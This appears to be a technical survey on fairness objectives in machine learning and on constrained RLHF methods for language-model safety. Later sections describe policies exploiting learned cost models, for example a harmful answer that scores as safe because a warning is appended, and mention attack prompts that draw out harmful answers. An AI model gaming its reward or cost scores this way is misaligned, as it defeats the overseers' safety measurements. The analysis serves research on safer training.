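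*Original Position Arguments* describes a separate objection that Amartya Sen raised in 1970. The difference principle can rank two options equally even when one is better for some people and worse for nobody. For example, a model with losses of 0.22 and 0.25 has the same worst-group loss as Y, although Y is better for the majority. One solution is to break ties by comparing the second-worst-off group, then the third, and so on. Martinez and colleagues instead consider only models that are Pareto efficient, meaning that no other model lowers one group's loss without raising another's. They call this "no unnecessary harm".

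### The algorithm as a game

Let L_k(h) be the loss of group k under model h. The epigraph form turns the minimax problem into a constrained one, with a limit on every group's loss. As in the earlier maximin example of a robot serving two people, the multipliers w_k on these limits must sum to one, so the Lagrangian reduces to the weighted average Σ w_k L_k(h). The group weights are therefore constraint multipliers. Finding them is a game between a regulator, which shifts weight towards groups with high losses, and a learner, which retrains the model to minimise the weighted loss.

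Diana and colleagues start with each weight equal to the group's share of the data, so the first model is the ordinary average-loss model. After each round, they multiply w_k by e^(ηL_k), where η is a step size, which gradually shifts weight towards the worst-off group. In the example, the learner first chooses X. With η = 1, X's losses raise the minority's weight from 0.20 to 0.27. Y has the lower weighted loss once that weight exceeds 0.24, so the learner switches to Y. The minority is still worse off under Y, so its weight keeps rising towards 1, but Y remains the best reply because no weights make Z the best reply.

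The final model is a random draw from all the models trained along the way. After 100 rounds, one of them is X and 99 are Y, which gives the minority an expected loss of 0.2525. Diana and colleagues prove that, for K groups, (ln K)/(2ε²) rounds bring the worst-group loss within ε of the minimum. With four groups and ε = 0.01, that is about 6,900 retrainings. The proof assumes that the learner finds the best model in every round, which is realistic for linear regression but not for most classifiers.

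They also give a version for developers who find that pure minimax raises the average loss too much. It minimises the average loss subject to L_k(h) ≤ d for every group, where the developer chooses d. The learner minimises Σ (p_k + ν_k)L_k(h), where p_k is group k's share of the data and each multiplier ν_k follows the primal-dual rule used for CMDPs. These multipliers need not sum to one, since the limit is now fixed. With d = 0.30 and only X, Y and Z available, the best choice is to use X for a fifth of requests and Y for the rest. The minority's multiplier settles at 0.056, so relaxing its limit by 0.01 would lower the average loss by about 0.0006. This version also handles the case of model V, because a developer who accepts a worst-group loss of 0.26 can choose V.

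### What the majority gives up

Protecting the worst-off group can lower average performance much more in some problems than in others. Martinez and colleagues predicted deaths in intensive care from clinical notes in the MIMIC-III hospital dataset. They formed eight groups by age, ethnicity and whether the patient survived. An ordinary classifier was right for 89.5 per cent of patients but for 19.0 per cent of the worst-off group. Sampling all groups equally raised accuracy for the worst-off group to 66.8 per cent and lowered the average to 79.4 per cent. The minimax classifier reached 72.6 per cent for the worst-off group, with an average of 76.2 per cent.

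A loss of 13 points on average seems large, but the ordinary classifier did particularly badly on patients who later died, and a model that misses most deaths is of little use in predicting them. Elsewhere the trade-off was very small. In predicting income from census data, minimax training of a linear classifier raised accuracy for men, the worse-off group, from 80.5 to 81.0 per cent and lowered it for women from 92.3 to 91.9 per cent.

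Diana and colleagues traced the full trade-off between overall error and the worst-off group's false positive rate in the reoffending data, where a false positive can contribute to a wrongful detention. With no limit on that rate, it was about 0.37. Cutting it to zero raised the overall error to 0.44, because the model then predicts that nobody will reoffend. A limit of 0.05 gave an overall error of 0.39. Plotting this trade-off lets a policymaker see the overall error at each limit before choosing one.

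Martinez and colleagues assume that discrimination has not affected the labels, and protecting the worst-off group does not test that assumption. If police arrest one group more readily for the same conduct, a model can predict arrests equally well for everyone and still treat that group unfairly.

### Why large networks needed strong regularisation

For neural networks, the same objective is called group distributionally robust optimisation, or group DRO. Its uncertainty set contains every mixture of the groups. The worst mixture always consists of a single group, so the objective is the worst-group loss.

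Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, tested it on three datasets with misleading patterns. In Waterbirds, which they built from existing photographs, most waterbirds appear against water. Only 56 of the 4,795 training images show a waterbird on land. CelebA is a set of celebrity portraits used to test recognition of hair colour, and blond men are rare in it. MultiNLI tests whether one sentence follows from another, and words such as "never" usually signal a contradiction. The table gives the percentage accuracy on new examples from the worst group.

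| Dataset | Full training: average loss | Full training: group DRO | Stopped early: average loss | Stopped early: group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 60.0 | 76.9 | 6.7 | 86.0 |
| CelebA | 41.1 | 41.1 | 25.0 | 88.3 |
| MultiNLI | 65.7 | 66.4 | 66.0 | 77.7 |

With full training, group DRO helped on Waterbirds but made almost no difference on the other two datasets. The networks were large enough to classify nearly every training example correctly, so every group's training loss was close to zero and group DRO had no worst-off group to prioritise. The networks still did badly on new examples from the rare groups, because a network can memorise 56 pictures without learning what they have in common.

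Regularisation, which stops a network from fitting its training data perfectly, restores the conflict between groups. The network has to make some mistakes on the training data, and the objective determines which group they fall in. Sagawa and colleagues either stopped training early or greatly increased the usual penalty on large network weights, from 0.0001 to 1.0 for Waterbirds. Under the strong penalty, a network trained on average loss correctly classified only 35.7 per cent of the training examples in the worst Waterbirds group, while one trained with group DRO correctly classified 97.5 per cent. On MultiNLI, early stopping helped but the strong penalty did not. With early stopping, group DRO lowered average accuracy by about half a point to three points.

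A simpler remedy is to give each group a fixed weight inversely proportional to its size. With settings tuned for each method, this reached 88.0 per cent on Waterbirds, close to group DRO's 91.4, but only 64.8 per cent on MultiNLI, below even average-loss training. Some groups are harder to learn than others, and size alone is not enough to identify them.

There may also be no fixed group weights for which minimising the weighted average loss gives the best worst-case model. Suppose two groups have losses of 0 and 1 under one model, 1 and 0 under another, and 0.6 each under a third. The third model has the lowest worst-group loss, but its weighted average is always 0.6, while one of the first two always has a weighted average of at most 0.5. Sagawa and colleagues give an example of this kind for neural networks, whose losses are not convex. Choosing between the first two models at random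 with equal probability would give each group an expected loss of 0.5, which is why Diana and colleagues allow random draws in their proofs.

### Small groups and the choice of groups

A worst-group objective depends most on the groups with the least data. Suppose ten groups of 50 people all have a true error rate of 0.25. Each measured rate has a standard error of about 0.06, and the highest of the ten averages about 0.34. The regulator then moves weight to a group whose measured error is highest only by chance. Diana and colleagues prove a bound on the difference between measured and true worst-group error, which depends mainly on the size of the smallest group.

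Sagawa and colleagues respond by adding C/√n to each group's training loss, where n is the group's size and C is an adjustable constant, because they expect the model to do worse on new data than in training for small groups. With C = 2, this adds 0.27 to the loss for the 56 waterbirds on land and 0.03 for a group of 3,500. In the tests with the strong penalty, the adjustment raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds from 84.6 to 90.5 per cent and lowered average accuracy from 96.6 to 93.7 per cent. At C = 4, the adjustment was too strong and larger groups did worse. Collecting more data from the small group would address the cause directly.

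The result also depends on how the developer defines the groups. Suppose two sexes and two ethnicities form four equally large groups. In one ethnicity, the loss is 0.05 for women and 0.45 for men, and in the other it is the reverse. Each sex and each ethnicity then averages 0.25, so a developer who checks sex and ethnicity separately finds no disparity. The algorithms of Diana and colleagues accept overlapping groups, so the developer can also include every combination of sex and ethnicity. The number of rounds grows only with the logarithm of the number of groups, but every subdivision leaves fewer people in each group and makes the estimates noisier.

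### Protecting groups without labels

Many services do not know which groups their users belong to. Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues (2018), in *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization*, assume only that every group makes up at least a share p_min of users. They minimise the worst average loss over all distributions Q that are close enough to the data distribution P:

E_P[(Q/P − 1)²] ≤ (1/p_min − 1)².

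For groups of up to half the population, this set is large enough to contain each group's own distribution. The worst case over the set is therefore at least as bad as the loss of any group, and pushing it down protects them all. An equivalent formula resembles the one for CVaR:

min over t of { t + C·√(E[max(0, ℓ − t)²]) },

where ℓ is the loss on one example and C grows as p_min shrinks. Examples with losses below the threshold t have no influence, and the square gives extra weight to the worst ones.

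Whether this method finds the right people depends on how losses vary within groups. In a simplified version, the method minimises the average loss over the worst fifth of cases. If every minority user of the speech recogniser has a loss of exactly 0.50 under X and 0.25 under Y, the worst fifth is the minority and the method correctly selects Y. But if each request is either right or wrong, the worst fifth contains every error from both groups. The average loss is then 0.90 under X and 0.97 under Y, so the method selects X. Hashimoto and colleagues acknowledge that their bound can be loose in this way. They also warn that mislabelled or malicious data can look like a badly served minority, and consider the method unsuitable for decisions about loans, crime or admissions.

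### When badly served users leave

Rawls also argued that the difference principle is stable, because minorities consent to an arrangement that looks after them. Hashimoto and colleagues turn this into a model of users who stay or leave. If N_k users of group k have loss L_k, the expected number in the next round is

N_k × (share who stay at loss L_k) + new arrivals.

Suppose that 80 majority users and 20 minority users start using the speech recogniser each round. The fraction of each group that leaves in a round equals that group's loss. Each group's size then settles at the level where as many users leave as join.

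| Model used throughout | Majority users | Minority users | Minority share |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 800 | 40 | 5% |
| Y | 444 | 80 | 15% |
| Z | 267 | 67 | 20% |

Under X, the minority shrinks from 20 to 5 per cent of users. X's advantage over Y in average loss then grows from 0.014 to 0.064, so X looks better with each retraining on current users. The table also shows that Y keeps only 524 users in total, compared with 840 for X, a drawback that a company would notice.

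In a simulation by Hashimoto and colleagues, two groups began with equal numbers and similar accuracy. Chance differences gave one group slightly more data, and training to minimise average loss then favoured that group. After about 300 rounds, the other group's accuracy collapsed in most runs. The researchers' method kept that accuracy at about 80 per cent.

They also tested an autocomplete system for tweets in African-American English and Standard American English. A thousand paid participants used it to copy tweets and said whether they would keep using it. Compared with average-loss training, the robust method raised median satisfaction for African-American English from 3.7 to 4.0 out of 5 and retention from 0.70 to 0.85. Both fell slightly for Standard American English. The participants did not necessarily speak the dialect of the tweets they copied, and the researchers simulated the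 long-run user numbers from the survey answers.

### Fairness limits in sequential decisions

Repeated retraining is a sequential decision problem in which the state includes the number of users in each group, and the choice of model affects who remains. Many fairness requirements fit directly into a CMDP. A limit on a group's total discounted loss is an ordinary cost limit. A limit ε on the gap between two groups becomes two limits, J_1 − J_2 ≤ ε and J_2 − J_1 ≤ ε. A limit d on the loss per user looks harder because it is a ratio, but it is equivalent to

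E[ Σ_t γ^t (total loss of group k at step t − d × number of its users at step t) ] ≤ 0,

which again has the form of an expected discounted cost. The methods for CMDPs then apply, with one multiplier for each limit.

A limit can also apply to the long-run effect. If the developer requires at least 60 minority users in the long run, the minority's loss may not exceed 20/60, or one third. Of the mixtures of X and Y that meet this limit, the one with the lowest majority loss uses X for a third of requests, which keeps about 522 majority users. Checking an ordinary fairness limit once, at the start, would not show whether this requirement holds. Hashimoto and colleagues cite a 2018 study by Liu and colleagues, which found that imposing a fairness constraint at each step does not ensure fairness over time.

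Long-run measures can mislead too. Suppose a model has a loss of 0.1 for half of the arriving minority users and 0.9 for the other half. The group settles at 111 users with an average loss of 0.18. A model with a loss of 0.25 for everyone settles at 80 users. The first model looks better on both group size and average loss because most of the users with the higher loss leave quickly and are no longer counted. Its average loss on new arrivals is 0.5, twice that of the second model.

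The robot that serves two people gives each an expected payoff of 6 by going fast one time in three. But in each run, the worse-off person gets 2 if the robot goes fast and 4 if it goes slow, an average of 3.3. Always going slow guarantees 4 to whoever is worse off. Randomising is fair to people who use the robot many times and can expect their turns to even out, but the lowest payoff in each run may matter more to someone who depends on it once.

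### Whose preferences a language model learns

RLHF, the usual way of training a language model on human judgements, raises the same problem. Annotators compare pairs of answers, and a reward model learns a score r for each answer so that

probability of preferring answer 1 = e^(r_1) / (e^(r_1) + e^(r_2)).

Training then maximises the score minus β times the KL divergence from the original model, which keeps the new model from drifting too far.

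Suppose that 80 per cent of annotators prefer the first of two answers with probability 0.9, and the rest prefer it with probability 0.1. A single reward model learns the pooled probability, 0.74, and scores the first answer higher by 1.05. If the original model gave both answers equally often and β = 0.5, the trained model gives the first answer 89 per cent of the time, even though the minority prefers the second with probability 0.9.

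Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, prove a general version of this for rewards that are linear in given features. They give a lower bound on how much a group loses when the model is trained on a single reward instead of being tailored to that group. The bound rises as the group's preferences become more distinctive and as its share of the annotators falls. The result is narrower than their name for it, an "impossibility result", suggests. When groups want opposite answers to the same prompt, any single language model, including one trained by their own method, must disappoint somebody. One model can serve both groups if the prompt reveals what the user wants.

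Their method first sorts annotators into a chosen number of groups. It assigns each annotator to the reward model that best predicts their choices, refits each reward model on its own annotators, and repeats. The language model then trains on whichever group currently has the lowest expected reward. Sagawa and colleagues had found that changing the group weights gradually, rather than always picking the worst group, was important for stability.

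*One-Shot Safety Alignment for Large Language Models via Optimal Dualization* (2024) rewrites the objective with group weights that sum to one. It then claims that one group has all the weight at the solution, which would make the calculation much simpler. The claim fails in the example above if each group's two rewards are 1.1 and −1.1. With all the weight on the minority, the language model would mostly give the second answer, and the majority would be worst off. The correct weights are one half each, so the model gives both answers equally often.

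As with uncertain rewards, the maximin choice depends on where each scale starts. The preference formula uses only differences between rewards, so choice data alone cannot determine which group is worst off. For example, adding 1 to both of the minority's rewards fits the annotators' choices equally well but makes the minority look better off, and the maximin model then gives the first answer 73 per cent of the time.

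In a small experiment with the language model GPT-2, 80 per cent of the preference data favoured positive film reviews and 20 per cent favoured short ones. Training on a single reward produced positive but long reviews, while MaxMin-RLHF produced reviews that were both positive and short. These two preferences are compatible, which makes the task easier than one where preferences conflict.

The larger experiments used Tulu2-7B, a seven-billion-parameter model, and three pairs of groups with different preferences. When one group outnumbered the other by ten to one, a single reward model correctly predicted 72 per cent of the majority's choices but only 42 per cent of the minority's, which is worse than guessing. The next table shows the percentage of each trained model's answers that beat the original model's, by the standards of the first and second group in each pair.

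| Pair | MaxMin-RLHF | Single reward, equal groups | Single reward, ten to one |
|---|---|---|---|
| P1 | 57.5 / 60.0 | 56.0 / 52.0 | 55.1 / 45.1 |
| P2 | 54.5 / 56.0 | 53.7 / 54.0 | 54.0 / 46.0 |
| P3 | 57.8 / 55.6 | 55.9 / 52.6 | 56.0 / 45.0 |

Chakraborty and colleagues describe an even split of simulated annotators for learning the separate reward models, so the middle column is the fairer comparison. MaxMin-RLHF did better for both groups in all three pairs, but five of the six gains were three points or less. With 50 test prompts, a single win rate has a standard error of about seven points. GPT-4 both simulated the annotators and judged the answers, so the experiment doesn't show how well the method would find and serve groups of real people.

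## Constraints in the training of language models

RLHF usually trains a language model on a single score that combines an answer's usefulness and harmfulness. In 2023, researchers scored the two separately and treated harm as the cost in a CMDP. Later work, such as *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025), starts from this formulation.

### Answers as actions

In the simplest version, the prompt x is the state, the whole answer y is the action, and the episode ends after one step. A helpfulness score r(x,y) is the reward and a harmfulness score c(x,y) is the cost. The problem is to

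maximise E[r(x,y)] − β·D_KL subject to E[c(x,y)] ≤ d,

where the averages are over prompts and the model's answers, and the KL term is the same as in ordinary RLHF.

In this version, the policy does not affect which prompts arrive, so there is no shift in the states visited, the main source of error in CPO's cost prediction. The difficulty is instead getting accurate scores, because other neural networks estimate both the reward and the cost for a language model, whereas Safety Gym's software reports every collision correctly.

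Training usually treats each token (a word or part of one) as a separate action. The state is the prompt plus the text so far, and the two scores arrive only after the last token.

### Separate labels for help and harm

Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023), in *Safe RLHF*, presented the first method to combine constrained reinforcement learning with RLHF. They started with the problem of labelling answers when helpfulness and harmlessness conflict. A model asked how to become a serial killer may give a complete, well-organised answer, or it may refuse and explain the legal risks. The complete answer is more helpful but also more harmful, so an annotator who has to pick one overall winner must also decide how much each quality counts.

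In Safe RLHF, annotators first marked each answer as safe or unsafe. An answer counted as safe only if it posed no risk in any of 14 categories, such as violence, privacy violation and self-harm. The annotators then ranked pairs of answers twice, once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness.

Asking annotators about helpfulness and safety separately made their labels more consistent. They agreed 69.0 per cent of the time on helpfulness and 66.5 per cent on safety, compared with 61.7 per cent when they gave a single overall preference. They still disagreed about safety in about a third of cases, which limits how accurate any model trained on their labels can be.

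### A cost model with a meaningful zero

The helpfulness rankings train a reward model in the usual way. The cost model uses both the harm rankings and the safe or unsafe labels. For a pair in which answer 1 is the more harmful, its training loss is

−log σ(c_1 − c_2) − log σ(s_1c_1) − log σ(s_2c_2),

where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), and s is +1 for an answer labelled unsafe and −1 for one labelled safe. The first term pushes the more harmful answer's cost above the other's. The other two push unsafe answers above zero and safe ones below it. A cost of 2, for example, means that the model puts the probability that the answer is unsafe at 88 per cent.

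Rankings alone can't determine this boundary, because they depend only on differences between costs. The labels define what a cost of zero means, and a limit on average cost would be meaningless without that definition.

### The multiplier in Safe RLHF

Dai and colleagues trained the language model with PPO on the reward minus ν times the cost, divided by 1 + ν as in the PID method. They estimated the average cost J_C from a moving average of recent scores and updated the multiplier by

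ln ν ← ln ν + αν(J_C − d).

The usual primal-dual rule adds α(J_C − d) to the multiplier ν. Updating the logarithm instead keeps ν positive without a separate rule, but a small multiplier then increases slowly. If α is 0.04, as in the later rounds of Safe RLHF, and the average cost is 5 above the limit, one update raises a multiplier of 1 to 1.22 but a multiplier of 0.1 only to 0.102. The usual rule would add 0.2 to either.

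The limit was 0 in the first round and −3 in the second and third. A limit below zero requires the average answer to be on the safe side of the boundary by a margin.

### Three rounds of training

Dai and colleagues started with Alpaca-7B, an early open chat model with seven billion parameters. In each round, they generated three to six answers to each prompt, collected labels, trained new reward and cost models, and then trained the language model. Before the second and third rounds, they also attacked the current model with prompts designed to draw out harmful answers, and added the successful prompts to the training set.

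Annotators judged 53.08 per cent of the original model's answers to the evaluation prompts harmful, compared with 2.45 per cent after three rounds of training. On the Elo scale used in chess, human judges put the final model 364 points above the original for helpfulness and 238 points above it for harmlessness. These gaps correspond to winning about 89 and 80 per cent of comparisons. With GPT-4 as the judge, the gains were 245 points for helpfulness and 268 for harmlessness.

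The drop in harm came from new labels and new attack prompts as well as the constraint. Comparisons within the first round better isolate the method's effect. Conventional RLHF on the same answers, using a single overall preference, made the model much more helpful but improved harmlessness far less than Safe RLHF did.

Dai and colleagues also tried seven fixed penalties on cost, from 0.01 to 100. Penalties of 0.5 or less, or of 5 or more, favoured one goal to the detriment of the other, much as fixed penalties had done for the ant robot in 2017. Penalties of 1 and 2 gave a better balance but still did worse than the adjustable multiplier in GPT-4 evaluations.

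### A ceiling on the reward

The other early use of constraints dealt with the reward. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2023), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, had studied what happens when a language model is trained too hard on an imperfect score. They used a fixed "gold-standard" model in place of human judges, trained a second reward model on its labels, and optimised against that second model. Beyond some point, further optimisation can lower the answers' gold-standard scores.

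*Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF* (Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues, 2023) studies rewards made up of several scores and uses constraints to stop the policy from pushing any score past the point where it is a useful guide. The paper found that this point depends strongly on how the scores are correlated, so a designer can't safely set each threshold by looking at one score alone. The Lagrange multipliers act as weights on the scores and change during training, so the designer doesn't have to choose the weights by hand.

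Finding the thresholds requires a better measure of quality. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) re-implemented the method with a single learned score. It trained several policies without any KL penalty, plotted their results against a gold-standard model, and used the most cautious turning point as the threshold. Outside such experiments there is no gold-standard model, so human judgements take its place at much greater expense. Moskovitz and colleagues reduced the work with a search that finds the thresholds during a single training run.

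### How safe answers offset harmful ones

Dai and colleagues first required a cost c(x,y) ≤ 0 for every answer y to every prompt x. They considered this too hard to enforce with reinforcement learning and replaced it with a limit on the average cost. Very safe answers can then offset unsafe ones, which Peng, Guo and colleagues (2024) call "safety compensation" in *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization*. If a model gives one answer with a cost of −10 and another with a cost of 5, the average is −2.5, so the model meets a limit of zero even though one of the two answers is unsafe.

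This problem was milder for the robots in earlier sections because their costs were never negative. If the average cost of a run is at most 25, no more than a quarter of runs can cost 100 or more. A learned harm score can fall below zero, so one emphatic refusal can offset several harmful answers in the average. Lowering the limit to −3 does not fix this, since the model can meet the new limit by lowering the score of its safest answer from −10 to −11.

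In one experiment, Peng and colleagues started from a model whose average cost was already below the limit, although nearly half of its answers were unsafe. Further training with a limit on average cost did not make the model safer, because the multiplier depends only on that average.

### A limit on every answer

Rectified Policy Optimization (RePO), by Peng and colleagues, replaces each cost with max(0, c) before averaging. In the example, the two answers then count as 0 and 5, so their average is 2.5 instead of −2.5. The new average is zero only if every answer is safe, so limiting it to zero restores the original constraint. UCP, the budget method for robots, applies the same replacement to whole runs.

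At each update, RePO sorts the recorded answers into safe and unsafe ones. It trains on helpfulness alone for the safe answers, and on

(helpfulness objective − ν × cost objective)/(1 + ν)

for the unsafe ones. The price ν then rises by α times the average of max(0, c), up to a fixed ceiling. It never falls, because the measured quantity can't be negative. For the same reason, no policy can be strictly below the limit, so the usual argument for a zero duality gap does not apply. Peng and colleagues therefore treat ν as a growing penalty and not as a Lagrange multiplier.

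The experiments used two models to compare RePO with Safe RLHF and SACPO, a method that trains on helpfulness and safety preferences in turn. The "safe" columns give the percentage of answers that the cost model and GPT-4 classified as safe.

| Starting model | Method | Change in reward | Average cost | Safe, cost model | Safe, GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca-7B | None | – | 6.24 | 44.0 | 23.7 |
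| | Safe RLHF | −0.71 | −12.50 | 90.6 | 51.2 |
| | SACPO | −0.19 | −8.32 | 80.7 | 59.5 |
| | RePO | +1.01 | −13.85 | 96.1 | 72.0 |
| Llama3.2-3B | None | – | 7.51 | 41.6 | 22.0 |
| | Safe RLHF | −1.20 | −6.92 | 76.7 | 45.9 |
| | SACPO | +2.90 | 4.12 | 53.7 | 25.0 |
| | RePO | +0.16 | −12.43 | 91.5 | 68.6 |

On Llama3.2-3B, Safe RLHF has an average cost far below zero, but almost a quarter of its answers are unsafe. This is a clear case of compensation, where very safe answers offset unsafe ones in the average. On Alpaca-7B, Safe RLHF and RePO have similar average costs, but RePO gives fewer than half as many unsafe answers. SACPO fails differently on Llama3.2-3B because its average cost is above zero, which breaks even the weaker limit on average cost.

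The cost-model columns overstate the safety of all three methods to some degree, and of RePO most directly, because the same cost model was used to train it and to grade its answers. GPT-4 found 28 per cent of RePO's Alpaca answers unsafe, while the cost model found 4 per cent unsafe. The two figures are not strictly comparable, because GPT-4 judged answers to mostly different prompts. For both language models, RePO still had the highest share of answers that GPT-4 judged safe, so its lead doesn't depend on the shared cost model.

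### A statistical test before acceptance

Training can also end with a policy that seems to meet its limit only because of lucky samples. Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, add an acceptance test. They set aside some prompts before training, measure the trained model's costs on them, and compute

average cost + t·(standard deviation)/√m,

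where m is the number of test answers and t comes from Student's t-distribution. If this upper bound is at or below the limit, the algorithm returns the model. Otherwise it returns "No Solution Found", and the developer may fall back on the original model. The probability of accepting a model whose true average cost is above the limit is then at most δ, which the developer chooses.

Suppose the average measured cost is −1, the standard deviation is 10, the limit is 0 and δ is 0.1. With 400 test answers, the bound is −0.36, so the model passes. With 100 test answers, the bound is 0.29, so the model fails even though its measured average is the same.

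To make success likely, the training stage uses a stricter constraint: the average cost plus K standard deviations must stay within the limit. K grows as the batches of training answers get smaller. With Chittepu and colleagues' settings, batches of 64 and 4,000 test prompts would make K about 0.69. When the standard deviation is 10, this gives a margin of 6.9, while the test requires only 0.2. The stricter constraint also discourages compensation to some extent, because mixing very safe and unsafe answers raises the standard deviation. For example, the two answers that cost −10 and 5 would fail it.

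Chittepu and colleagues ran the method 30 times on a model with 1.5 billion parameters, with δ = 0.1, and it never returned an unsafe model. If the true failure rate were 10 per cent, 30 independent runs would all succeed only about 4 per cent of the time. The result is therefore good evidence that the rate is below 10 per cent, though the runs drew on overlapping data. Every model passed the test, so the experiment did not show that the test can reject an unsafe model.

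In a second experiment, Llama3.2-3B was trained once for each of five limits. Safe RLHF met limits of 0, −4 and −7 but not −9 or −12, while the high-confidence method met all five. In GPT-4's comparison of answers to 100 new prompts, the high-confidence method beat Safe RLHF by 46 to 29 on harmlessness and 55 to 30 on helpfulness, with ties in the rest. The high-confidence method's stricter training constraint may explain most of the gain in safety, and a comparison with Safe RLHF at a lower limit would have helped to test this.

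The "high-confidence safety" guarantee covers only the average of a learned cost, so a model with many unsafe answers can still pass. Chittepu and colleagues acknowledge that the guarantee also assumes the same mix of prompts in training and in use, which fails when people rephrase requests to get past the model's refusals. The test can establish with high confidence that the average cost is below zero, but their cost model learns from rankings alone, without the safe and unsafe labels, so nothing in its training data makes zero the boundary between safe and harmful answers.

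Applying the same test to the share of unsafe answers instead of the average cost would prevent low costs on some answers from offsetting high costs on others. RAD, a later method from the same line of work, constrains the whole distribution of costs, according to *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026).

### Finding the multiplier first

Safe RLHF takes a lot of computation because it requires training a reward model, a cost model and a language model, and running them together while the multiplier converges. In *Enhancing LLM Safety via Constrained Direct Preference Optimization*, Liu, Zheng and Sun (2024) say that constrained RLHF is also often unstable.

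*One-Shot Safety Alignment for Large Language Models via Optimal Dualization* finds the multiplier before training the language model at all. This is possible because of the KL penalty. For a given price ν, the best policy has the known form

π_ν(y|x) ∝ π_0(y|x)·exp((r − νc)/β),

where π_0 is the original model. Substituting this policy into the Lagrangian leaves a function of ν alone:

β·E_x[ log E_{y∼π_0} exp((r − νc)/β) ] + νd.

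The right multiplier minimises this function. Estimating the function requires only the original model's answers and their scores. The method then trains the language model once on r − νc, with ν fixed.

Suppose the original model gives a detailed answer half the time and a cautious one half the time. The detailed answer has a reward of 2 and a cost of 1, the cautious one has a reward of 0 and a cost of −1, and β is 1. Without a limit on average cost, training would raise the share of detailed answers to 88 per cent, for an average cost of 0.76. With a limit of zero, the function is smallest at ν = 1, where both answers score 1, so the model keeps giving each half the time.

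The KL penalty leaves exactly one best policy for each weight on the constraint, as the entropy bonus did for the fast-or-slow robot. In theory, then, a fixed weight works as well as an adjustable one if it has the right value. Dai and colleagues' finding that fixed weights of 1 and 2 did worse must have another explanation. Perhaps they didn't try the right value, or perhaps adjusting the weight during training helped.

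The estimate becomes difficult when β is small, because a few high-scoring samples can determine the result. At β = 0.1, the reward gap of 2 in the example gives the detailed answer almost half a billion times the weight of the cautious one, before any penalty for cost. The multiplier also stays fixed during the final training, even if the trained policy falls short of the ideal one and its average cost ends up too high. The paper leaves imperfect reward and safety models, and experiments on several constraints at once, to future work.

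### Training directly on labelled pairs

A third group of methods builds on direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the language model on preference pairs without a separate reward model. For each pair, it widens the gap

g = β·log(π(y⁺)/π_0(y⁺)) − β·log(π(y⁻)/π_0(y⁻))

between the preferred answer y⁺ and the rejected answer y⁻ by minimising −log σ(g).

Liu and colleagues add a multiplier to DPO and adjust it by the usual dual steps. They report higher rewards than Safe RLHF under the same safety constraint. *Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment* (2025) takes a similar approach and, as its title indicates, includes a convergence proof.

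SafeDPO, by Kim and colleagues, has no multiplier. It uses data that label each answer as safe or unsafe. According to *BSO* (2026), SafeDPO swaps any pair in which the preferred answer is unsafe and the rejected one is safe, so that the safe answer becomes the preferred one. In the serial-killer example, training then favours the refusal, however helpful annotators found the other answer. SafeDPO also applies a margin Δ to pairs that contain one safe and one unsafe answer, which pushes them further apart. With a gap of 1, a margin of 2 raises the loss from 0.31 to 1.31. *BSO* calls the margin a heuristic that does not follow from the optimisation problem.

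Swapping pairs takes little computation, and because each pair concerns a single prompt, a very safe answer to one prompt cannot compensate for a harmful answer to another. However, the method gives the designer less control, because the labels do not distinguish a rude answer from instructions for a weapon and there is no limit to set or check. SafeDPO also learns only from the recorded answers, while a method such as RePO scores the answers that the current policy produces.

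*Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* trades off reward against cost while the language model generates its answer, without changing the model's weights.

### When the policy exploits the cost model

Training a policy against a learned cost favours answers with low scores, including some harmful answers that the cost model scores too low. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes how a strongly optimised policy systematically exploits small errors in a score once it moves beyond the answers for which the score is reliable.

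The cost models in Safe RLHF ranked about a quarter of test pairs incorrectly. Their accuracy in telling safe answers from unsafe ones fell from 95.6 per cent in the first round to about 85 per cent in the next two, possibly because the attack prompts produced harder cases. Some successful attacks on the model being trained drew out answers that combined harmful information with a refusal or a criticism of it. A cost model that gives too much weight to refusal language would score such answers as safe.

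Exploitation of the cost model is especially damaging under a constraint. Suppose a harmful answer should have a cost of 4, but a warning at the end lowers its score to −6. The measured average cost falls, which lowers the multiplier and shifts training towards helpfulness when it should shift towards safety. RePO is vulnerable to the same error, since it treats any answer with a score below zero as safe. A statistical test on new prompts doesn't help either if it uses the same cost model. Peng and colleagues had to choose the scale of their two objectives carefully to keep the language model from producing meaningless text that scored well.

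One remedy is the KL penalty, which keeps the policy near the original model, where the scores are more reliable, but lowers the reward somewhat. Another is to collect new labels on the current model's answers and retrain the cost model, as Dai and colleagues did in each round. Retraining corrects the errors that annotators notice, but only after the policy has produced answers that exploit them.

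*Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) builds caution into the reward model. A policy searches for answers that the reward model rates highly, and the reward model is then trained to rate those answers lower while still predicting the recorded preferences. Of the reward models that fit the data, this training favours one that gives unfamiliar answers low scores. Inverse reward design uses similar reasoning to keep a robot away from lava. A cost model trained on the same principle would rate unfamiliar answers as harmful, with the usual risk that the policy refuses too often.

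### Conversations, agents and current practice

The experiments with Safe RLHF, RePO and the high-confidence method all score single responses to single prompts, using models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters. Some recent tests use even smaller models. *Robust General Utility for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses Safe RLHF's published reward and cost models to train a language model with 70 million parameters. These experiments provide little evidence about reasoning models, which work through long intermediate steps, or about agents that run programs and use websites.

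For an agent with tools, the problem becomes sequential again. Deleting a file changes what the agent can do next, and a series of actions can be harmful even if each looks harmless alone. A cost model that scores only the final answer would miss both. *Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Method for Safe Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) comes closer to this case by modelling continuing interaction with a person as a discounted CMDP with no fixed end. Its two primal-dual algorithms learn from human preferences without fitting a reward model and have convergence guarantees.

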